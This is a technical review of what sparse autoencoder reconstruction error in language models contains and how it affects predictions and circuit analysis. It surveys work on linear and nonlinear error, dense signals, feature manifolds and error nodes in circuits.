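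In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark found that simple regressions on the activation predict much of the SAE reconstruction error. They used this to split the error into two parts that behave differently as SAEs grow.

### Predicting the error from the activation

The experiments use the released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens. They kept only the tokens after position 200 to prevent position from affecting their results, because Lieberum and colleagues had found earlier tokens easier to reconstruct. Of the roughly 247,000 activations left, they used 150,000 to fit the regressions and the rest to test them.

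The cut also removes the attention sinks at the start of each text, so the results apply to ordinary tokens. In some models this removes most of the error. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand account for essentially all the squared error.

The simplest regression looks for a single vector a that predicts the size of the error:

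a · x ≈ ‖x − x̂‖²

Engels and colleagues report that it explains between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared error, across SAE sizes, sparsity levels and models.

A linear function can predict a squared length. Suppose a dictionary lacks three perpendicular features, "French", "legal" and "quoted", which have lengths 3, 2 and 1 whenever they are present. Let a be the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its length. On a quoted French sentence, the squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, and a · x is also 3·3 + 1·1 = 10. If features vary in strength, the match is no longer exact but can remain close. For independent features whose strengths follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the paper's formulas give a correlation of 0.90. (The printed value is 0.73, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) An error made up of missing features should therefore have a very predictable size.

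For SAEs with about 50 active latents, the error's predictability is low in the first few layers, climbs quickly to between 80% and 95%, dips slightly in the later middle layers and drops steeply in the last few. In the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, the token's identity predicts the error better than the activation does. Everywhere else, the activation is a better predictor than the token's identity, its activation norm, its number of active latents or the model's loss on it.

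Predicting the error vector itself is harder. Here the regression fits a whole matrix B:

Bx ≈ x − x̂

This explains between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over coordinates. The percentage is lower in SAEs with more latents or a larger number of active latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that such an average can differ from the share of the total error explained, because it weights every coordinate equally, regardless of its variance.

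B does more than correct shrinkage. Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs are about 10% shorter than the activations, so part of the error points along x. But the predicted error has a cosine of about 0.5 with x, and the cosine would be nearly 1 if B only corrected shrinkage.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bx, the linear error, and the remainder the nonlinear error. A feature that the SAE never represents produces linear error, while one that it represents on only some tokens produces mostly nonlinear error. Suppose a feature has direction y, perpendicular to all others, and its strength w varies evenly between 0 and 2. If the dictionary has no latent for it, the error is always w·y, which a linear map predicts perfectly. If the dictionary has a latent that is active only when w is above 1, the error is w·y below that threshold and zero above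 it, and the best linear prediction explains only 20% of the error's variance.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the total error follows the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. This gives an FVU of 0.31 for 16,000 latents, 0.25 for 131,000 and 0.22 for a million. The two parts are about equal at 16,000 latents, so the nonlinear part is roughly 0.16 there. Engels and colleagues found that it stays nearly constant as the dictionary grows, so by a million latents it would make up about 70% of the error. The fitted floor of 0.186 is slightly higher than 0.16, which suggests that a little linear error would also survive in a dictionary of any size.

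The floor is an extrapolation. Nonlinear error stays constant as the dictionary grows at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but this may only be true of middle layers. At an earlier and a later layer of each model, it falls somewhat as the dictionary grows, though there are too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. Nonlinear error also falls when more latents are active.

The pattern also holds for individual tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number predicts a larger SAE's errors well, though less well as the difference in size grows. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error on each token shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. So the tokens that a 16,000-latent SAE reconstructs poorly are largely the ones that a much larger SAE will also reconstruct poorly. Activations with large norms could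 produce some of this agreement, because the errors are not scaled by the norm, but a token's norm predicts its error much less well than the full activation does.

### Do the two parts really differ?

A regression can split any vector, so Engels and colleagues looked for signs that the two parts have different contents. They repeated the size prediction on each part, using 329 SAEs, and found that the size of the linear error was clearly easier to predict than that of the nonlinear error. This is partly because of how the linear error is defined. The size of x is almost perfectly predictable, as expected for a sum of nearly perpendicular features, and the linear error is x multiplied by a matrix, so it should have much of the same structure.

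In their other, less circular test, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one 16,000-latent SAE. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. Descriptions of the latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction restores the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither is harmless noise.

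Engels and colleagues first tried to reduce the nonlinear error by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches the dictionary for a good set of latents for each token. With the same number of active latents, total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. Poor choices by the encoder are therefore unlikely to be the main source of nonlinear error.

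Information from earlier in the model helped more. Engels and colleagues used reconstructions from the SAEs for the previous layer's residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs between it and layer 20. These predicted between 6% and 10% of the layer-20 error and between 4% and 14% of its nonlinear part. The comparison with gradient pursuit is slightly uneven because each additional SAE adds about 60 active latents. Still, the result shows that other sparse dictionaries can capture some of what the layer-20 SAE misses.

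### Features without a latent

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder, and that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, imperfectly. The error then has three sources:

x − x̂ = Σ_{i>m} w_i y_i + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

The sum covers features that have no latent, each with direction y_i and strength w_i. The last term is error that the SAE adds. They hypothesize that the linear error contains the missing features and the dense remainder, while the nonlinear error is mostly what the SAE adds.

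They checked this on artificial activations. They took an SAE's reconstructions as the "true" activations, ran them through the SAE again, hid some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise either to the input (a dense remainder) or to the output (error from the SAE). The estimates of the two noise sources correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, where the unexplained share changed with the number of hidden features even without noise. The split is therefore informative only if real features are arranged much like the SAE's own latents, which is hard to verify.

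Missing features account well for the linear error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. An SAE learns common features first, so missing features should cause the largest errors on rare tokens and unfamiliar text. SAEs do reconstruct rare tokens worse. The advantage of token identity as a predictor in the first few layers also fits this explanation, because activations there depend mostly on the token.

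*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* adds a theoretical condition on what can stay in the error. If adjusting a latent's response would, on average, reduce the error along that latent's direction, training would make the adjustment. A fully trained SAE therefore can't leave behind patterns too similar to what it has learned, but it can leave a feature that varies mostly while the existing latents are off. The condition should hold on the training text and may fail elsewhere. When SAEs trained on web text processed computer code, the clearest violations involved latents that were active on whitespace in code but on formatting or byte-level information in web text. These dictionaries evidently lack proper latents for some of the structure in code layout.

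If more features are present later in a text and in middle layers, missing features should also produce more error there. The error does rise along the sequence, and there is some evidence that it peaks in the middle layers of Gemma and Qwen. But missing features cannot explain a nonlinear error that hardly changes with dictionary size.

### Dense signals

A dense signal is present on a large share of tokens, so representing it takes an active latent on almost every token. Signals below the threshold set by the sparsity penalty go into the error, no matter how many latents the dictionary has. A hundred such signals, each adding 0.5 to a typical token's squared norm, would add 50 to the squared error on every token.

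SAEs do learn the stronger dense signals. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are accidents of training. They removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the last layer's activations in Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. Most very dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents to represent one line in the residual stream.

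These signals represent different things at different depths. Before about layer 10, many track position within a sentence or paragraph, and some early ones separate nouns, verbs and other content words from function words. In the last layer, some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and others regulate how certain the model's prediction is. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents.

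Some middle-layer pairs seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer; in another, it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and had a second language model judge which side's examples the resulting text resembled. At most about 5% of its judgements were "unclear" when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. An SAE can reconstruct such a signal perfectly without explaining it, because a dictionary assigns each direction one meaning for all texts.

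The limit on active latents seems to keep out weaker dense signals. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many dense latents and the size of the dictionary mattered much less. A control also supports the idea of a dense remainder. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.26 on GPT-2 small, but only to the power −0.04 on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. Ten times as many latents would cut the error by about 45% on the real activations and 9% on the noise.

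Dense signals that the SAE never represents would plausibly cause the small linear error that remains at any dictionary size. Dense signals that exceed the threshold on only some tokens would add nonlinear error, as in the earlier example.

The error is uneven across tokens, and the same tokens stand out at every dictionary size. It should be fairly even if dense signals were the main cause. The evidence from depth is mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that are dense is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The error in Gemma 2 also rises sharply at the end, where its size becomes harder to predict. But dense signals that stay steady across the middle layers would not produce a peak there, and in GPT-2 small the error falls at the end. These counts also cover only the dense signals that SAEs have learned, and the ones left in the error could be distributed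 differently.

### Curved features

Some concepts, such as dates, temperatures and colours, vary smoothly. Their activations can lie on a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of along one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop.

A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. Alternatively, each latent can cover a small arc. With one latent active per point, the reconstruction error averages 2.3% of the squared norm for 12 evenly spaced latents and 0.6% for 24.

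Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested which of these happens in practice. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and, for each manifold, added latents one at a time in order of how much variance they explained. With a compact solution, the explained variance would level off once the number of latents matched the dimension of the space containing the manifold, but the measured curves levelled off only well beyond that point. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that many partly redundant latents share the manifold and no small group covers it.

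The shape of the manifold largely survives in these reconstructions, so dilution is weak evidence that the error contains manifolds. However, Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Dilution may mainly harm other features, because latents that describe years in fine detail are unavailable for anything else. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how SAEs divide their latents among features. In this model, under some conditions, manifolds absorb so many latents that the SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents. It is unclear whether real SAEs meet these conditions.

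The calculation for the circle suggests how this could happen. With one active latent per point, the error on a d-dimensional manifold falls roughly as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of latents. Doubling n cuts the error by three quarters on a curve, but by only 16% on an eight-dimensional manifold. Adding latents for a common manifold of that kind can therefore remain worthwhile up to very large dictionary sizes. The error still tends to zero, but curvature alone could make it fall slowly enough to look like a floor over the sizes people can train.

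Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether the geometry of a model's activations predicts how SAEs scale. They measured the relative error of 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, trimming extreme tokens. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the activations, and how fast the error falls as dictionary size increases. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers in how fast the error falls, and intrinsic dimension alone explained 81%. On blocks of layers held out of the fit, both also predicted this rate better than any smooth function of depth did.

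Curvature and dimension rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds, varying the two independently. For manifolds of at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variation in the rate of improvement and curvature 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the largest SAE's error (51%, compared with 23% for dimension). The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, which was expected because the manifolds had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs had 32 active latents.

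The evidence from Gemma is harder to interpret. Zaher and colleagues measured curvature by comparing a token's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest and checking how much additional variance falls outside the main local directions. Ordinary flat features could produce the same signal, because a wider neighbourhood brings in tokens that differ in more features. Intrinsic dimension is similarly ambiguous, since many independent features also raise it. The depth profiles do not resolve this ambiguity. Curvature rises through the early layers and then stays high, while the error peaks mid-depth, dips, and rises again at the end. Intrinsic dimension follows the middle peak better but misses the final rise.

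If curved features contribute to the error, SAEs should also have more error on years, temperatures and colours than on equally common words whose meanings don't fall on a scale, and the gap should shrink only slowly as dictionaries grow. This prediction would be easy to test.

### Error that the SAE adds

Reconstruction error can also come from features the SAE has learned. Its latents may point in slightly wrong directions or have activations that are too small. A dictionary with too few latents may also merge features that often occur together, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls "hedging". The merged latent is then wrong whenever one feature occurs alone.

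Merging should become less of a problem as the dictionary grows, so it doesn't explain well why the nonlinear error stays constant. The limit on active latents explains it better. When a passage contains more features than the limit allows the SAE to represent, some go into the error even if the dictionary contains them all. Which features are left out depends on their relative strengths in that passage. This happens in the threshold example, where most of the error was nonlinear.

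Most of what Engels and colleagues observed fits this explanation. A larger dictionary doesn't raise the limit, so the nonlinear error stays the same, while more active latents reduce that error. Gradient pursuit can't help much because it works under the same limit, but SAEs on earlier components add active latents and recover some of what was left out. The crowded passages are the same for every dictionary, so large and small SAEs fail on the same tokens. Like missing features, the limit would also cause more error at later positions and in middle layers.

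This remains an inference, because Engels and colleagues did not separate features the SAE drops from features it represents wrongly. Training two SAEs of the same size on the same activations, with different random seeds, could help distinguish them. Error from badly placed directions should differ between the two, while error from dense signals and crowded-out features should be similar in both.

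## What the errors do to the model's predictions

How much an SAE error increases the model's loss depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Researchers have separated the two effects by comparing SAE errors with other errors of the same size, and by tracing the error through the computation behind a single prediction.

### SAE errors against random errors

The 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small that produced the misleading table of rare-looking tokens took the first approach. It used Bloom's residual-stream SAEs and two million tokens, in texts of 128. For each activation x, the experimenter measured the length of the SAE error, ε = ‖x − x̂‖. The model then ran once with x̂ in place of x and once with a random point at the same distance ε from x. The measure of damage was the KL divergence,

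KL = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the original model's probability for next token v and q(v) is the probability after the replacement. It is zero if the predictions stay the same. Unlike the loss, it also reflects changes among the tokens that did not come next.

The reconstructions did more damage than the random points at every layer. Their average KL divergence was between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, and the gap in loss was similar. Shrinkage did not cause the gap, since shortening the original activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect, and stretching the reconstruction to the original length slightly raised its KL divergence. The gap did not come from errors adding up along the text either, since replacing only the 32nd token still produced it. The gap was much smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, with ratios between 0.9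 and 1.7.

The damage varied across tokens. At layer 6, the experimenter compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random point, but many others were far worse. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the reconstructions, so a few extreme cases don't explain the average gap.

The random points may be an unfairly mild comparison, however. For a small error δ, the KL divergence is approximately

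KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where the matrix F describes how strongly the output responds to each direction. A random error spreads over all d directions equally, so its expected effect is ½ε² times the average response. Suppose the output responds equally to k directions and not at all to the rest. An error that stays within those k directions then has d/k times the effect of a random one. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a ratio of 2.2 would need k to be about 350, and a ratio of 4.5 would need about 170. An SAE error could produce the whole gap just by lying where activations normally vary, if those are also the directions the model uses.

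### A fairer comparison

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) changed activations early in GPT-2 small and found that the effect on the output depended strongly on the direction of the change. They did not test SAE errors. Rotating a real activation in a random direction had almost no effect up to about 40 degrees, while an artificial activation had no such plateau. Moving a real activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one with matching statistics. They proposed that models suppress small disturbances spread over many features, and that the difference between two real activations involves only a few hundred features.

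Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the second result. The direction from x towards another activation y is y − x, so moving along it also removes part of x itself. An SAE error need not do that. They therefore took two other activations, x₁ and x₂, and used the direction x₁ − x₂. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a sum of feature directions too:

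x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ_i [f_i(x₁) − f_i(x₂)] d_i

They also tried a version in which x₁ and x₂ were random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. At layer 6, this had nearly the same effect as using real activations. Most of the apparent advantage of real activations had evidently come from subtracting x, and Heimersheim and Mendel added a note to their post saying they were less confident in that result.

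Lee and Heimersheim then repeated the original comparison on SAE errors. The reconstructions again did much more damage than random points at the same distance, but the gap largely disappeared when they were compared with the new covariance-matched vectors. At layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values had nearly the same average KL divergence as these vectors. The match was less close at other layers. According to the blog version of the study, the reconstructions did more damage than the vectors at some layers and less at others. Lee and Heimersheim could not explain the differences between layers.

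The original measurement is still valid, but the conclusion that SAE errors are abnormally harmful for their size is not, at least on average in GPT-2 small. This is only mildly reassuring, because the errors still do about as much damage as a step of the same length between ordinary activations. If they lay mostly in directions the model ignores, they would do less damage than random noise. The comparison with 500 random points also used the old baseline. Nobody has repeated it with the new one, so it is unclear whether the worst reconstructions are worse than expected for errors of their size.

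Lee and Heimersheim also rescaled the errors to compare them at equal lengths. Among ordinary SAEs, those with fewer active latents produced errors with a stronger effect, probably because a tighter limit forces an SAE to drop more important features. Errors from end-to-end SAEs, which train on the model's output instead of on squared error, had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly. For comparison, the average distance between two activations is 82. An SAE can evidently leave a large error that the model hardly responds to, but only if its training rewards this.

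*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports that models are more sensitive to directions that isolate one contrast than to mixtures of such directions. The same pattern is weaker for SAE latents and absent for random directions. The average SAE error has about the same effect as a mixture, so it more likely contains many features than one or two large ones.

Explained variance can improve while the model's behaviour gets worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports this for middle-layer SAEs with increasing scale at fixed sparsity. It attributes the improvement to growing variance in the activations, much as massive activations inflate a pooled score.

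### Error nodes

Averages over ordinary text hide which computations the error takes part in. Researchers look for these with circuit analysis, which identifies the parts of a model that produce one particular behaviour. To express a circuit in latents, they need SAEs at many layers at once, and the errors accumulate. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, the combined effect all but destroys the model's performance.

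Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid this by keeping the error. At each site they write

x = x̂ + e

and treat e as a node of its own beside the latents. Adding it back makes the model's output identical to the original. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a latent contributes one number to the graph at each token, while an error node is a vector with 2,304 coordinates and no description.

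To measure a node's importance, Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of node a is the change in m when a takes its value from the second input while everything else starts from the first:

IE(a) = m(first input, with a from the second) − m(first input)

Running the model separately for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effect from gradients:

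IE(a) ≈ ∇_a m · (a_second − a_first)

The same formula applies to a single latent and to a whole error vector. An error that is identical for both inputs scores zero, however large it is. A high score means the error differs between singular and plural subjects and the difference affects the model's prediction.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out a drawback of including error nodes in a circuit. Information that would otherwise have to appear in an SAE's latents can pass through the error node unlabelled, and the worse the SAE, the more information passes this way. A circuit can then reproduce the model's behaviour very well because its error nodes carry what its SAEs fail to explain.

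### How much of the behaviour depends on them

Marks and colleagues tested circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They replaced every node outside a circuit C with its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the score of the full model and m(∅) the score with every node at its average. If the full model scores 5, the averaged one 1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.5. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour. But when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance broke down, and adding more latents did not bring it back to the full model's level. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP outputs did less harm, as the bottleneck explanation would predict.

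In Pythia-70M, the errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations, according to an earlier version of the paper. A modest share of the variance can therefore be essential when SAEs are used at every layer. In that version, Marks and colleagues also note that error nodes generally accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, though this was an impression and they give no figures.

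The errors are not sufficient, either. Removing a few important latents eliminated the models' performance on the task even with every error node in place. Performance on this task therefore depends on both the latents and the errors.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) supports the first half of this on other tasks. Li and Subramani put SAEs after all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and held each error at its original value while they removed latents. For two-digit addition, removing the latents that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples reduced accuracy to zero. This is a demanding test because the errors at later layers still contained any information they had held in the original run, but that was not enough to restore the correct answer.

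In another task, the model had to name the recipient in a sentence about one person giving something to another. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own most important latents instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. So in this task, the errors alone were not enough for the model to predict the name.

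Li and Subramani report the size of the errors, but they do not measure the share of the effect that passes through them. On their task prompts, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. For an SAE of the same width at layer 22, Delisle and Tan measured 25% on Wikipedia text, with somewhat fewer active latents. The task prompts may be harder to reconstruct, since they consist of sums, logical expressions and multiple-choice questions. They also follow fixed templates, which could reduce the total variance and so raise the unexplained percentage. Either way, published scores on general text can be a poor guide to how much a circuit leaves in its error nodes.

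### Error nodes in Anthropic's circuit tracing

Anthropic's method differs in what its dictionaries reconstruct. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

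ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k holds the activations of the latents at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} contains the directions they write at layer ℓ. The error is y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, the part of the real MLP output that the latents fail to reconstruct.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with these predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. To study a single prompt exactly, they added the errors from the original run back in and froze the attention patterns and the normalisation's scaling factors. The input to each latent is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error nodes.

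This makes it easy to calculate how much of a latent's input is unexplained. If earlier latents and embeddings contribute 6 to the input and error nodes contribute 4, 40% of it is unexplained. A reader can't trace that 40% further back, because error nodes in these graphs have outgoing connections but no incoming ones. In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, error nodes can also have incoming connections, so a reader can at least see which latents influence them.

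The graph also misses some influences that the error nodes don't contain. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed. Matching the output exactly does not prove that the latents work as the model does, so they also check how both respond to changes in individual latents. The responses mostly agree.

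Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues write in *What is the functional role of SAE errors* that error nodes in these graphs often have a substantial share of the influence, particularly on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. This is a general observation rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence that SAEs reconstruct rare tokens and unfamiliar text less well.

### A case traced by layer and token

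Kutsyk and colleagues provide the most detailed account of where error nodes matter, for one task in Gemma 2 2B. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "The girls that the assistants hate", and has to continue with "go" instead of "goes", so it must retain whether the first noun is singular or plural across a clause that contains another noun. They studied only the error nodes of the residual stream, because removing the others did much less harm.

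Faithfulness scores can take extreme values on prompts where the model has no clear preference, because the denominator is close to zero. Correcting this by keeping only the prompts on which the model was confident, about 16,000 of 50,000, lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with roughly 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

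The most important error nodes occur at two tokens, "that" and the last word before the verb. At the last word, their effect peaks at layer 17 and drops sharply after layer 18. Kutsyk and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the errors in groups of adjacent layers with their averages. Among groups of four, layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and groups starting at layer 18 or later mattered very little. Replacing the errors in layers 11 to 18, the most important group of eight, reduced faithfulness to 0.3.

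The layers where errors matter most are thus in the middle and early second half of a 26-layer model. Errors after layer 18 have little effect on this task, even though Delisle and Tan measured content error as high at layer 22 as at layer 12 in the same model. The exception is the last layer, where the error node matters and restoring earlier latents does not compensate for removing it.

Kutsyk and colleagues replaced the errors at the last word with their averages at every layer except the final two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored the most important latents in certain layers to their original values, while keeping the errors at their averages.

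| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top latent of layer 18, for plural subjects | About the same |
| The top 25 of layer 18 | Up to 0.6 |
| The top 25 of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.8 |
| The top 3 of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

The effect of the errors therefore passes largely through a small group of latents in layers 18 to 21. This is weak evidence about what the errors contain, because these later latents already represent the subject's number or the form of the verb, and restoring them would repair the prediction whatever had gone wrong earlier. Models can also use one part to compensate for damage to another, which makes the effect of removing any single group of nodes look too small.

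### Which computations the errors contain

For this task, the scores show that the errors contain information about the subject's number, because an error that was the same for singular and plural subjects would score zero. The scores also suggest that some of this information reaches the last word early, by a route that the latents do not show. In the circuit's latents, attention brings the subject's number to the last word only at layer 16, but errors at the last word already matter at layers 14 and 15.

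The errors may also hold something common to all these sentences, such as their grammatical structure, though the evidence for this is weaker. Setting the errors to zero reduced faithfulness more than setting them to their averages, whereas the choice made little difference for latents. Averages keep what all the prompts share, which zeroing removes. But averaging the errors did less damage only when nothing else changed. When Kutsyk and colleagues also restored later latents, they were surprised to find that zeroing the errors gave better results.

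Any further explanation is conjecture. Kutsyk and colleagues favour the idea that the model computes some features in steps across several layers, and that an SAE learns only the finished feature, leaving the unfinished steps in the error. They tried to test this with a single dictionary trained on many layers at once, but could not get it to train well. They also consider that the errors may contain ordinary features the SAEs failed to learn, though they find it odd that about a dozen SAEs in a row would miss something as common as verb agreement.

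The sparsity penalty could account for this without any unusual kind of feature. Suppose that the direction for a plural subject has a strength of 0.6 at layer 16, 1.2 at layer 17 and 1.8 at layer 18, and that the penalty for using a latent is λ = 1.5. The squared strengths are 0.36, 1.44 and 3.24. Only the last exceeds the penalty, so the feature is entirely in the error at layers 16 and 17, growing between them, and moves into a latent at layer 18. The error nodes follow this pattern, apart from their effect before layer 16. One could test this explanation by checking whether the layer-17 error differs between singular and plural subjects along the direction of the layer-18 latent.

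Errors might also contain logical combinations of features. A model could have a direction for "exactly one of these two statements is true", which would be useful in a computation but too obscure for the SAE to learn a latent for it. Hua looked for such combinations at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, in sentences like "Alice: The city of Baku is in Ukraine". One combination was whether either Alice was speaking or the sentence was true, but not both. Simple classifiers recovered the combinations more accurately from the SAE error than from the reconstruction, but the same was true of the basic facts, so the advantage was not specific to combinations. In a follow-up on other classification tasks, a better method of fitting the classifiers removed the error's advantage over the full activation.
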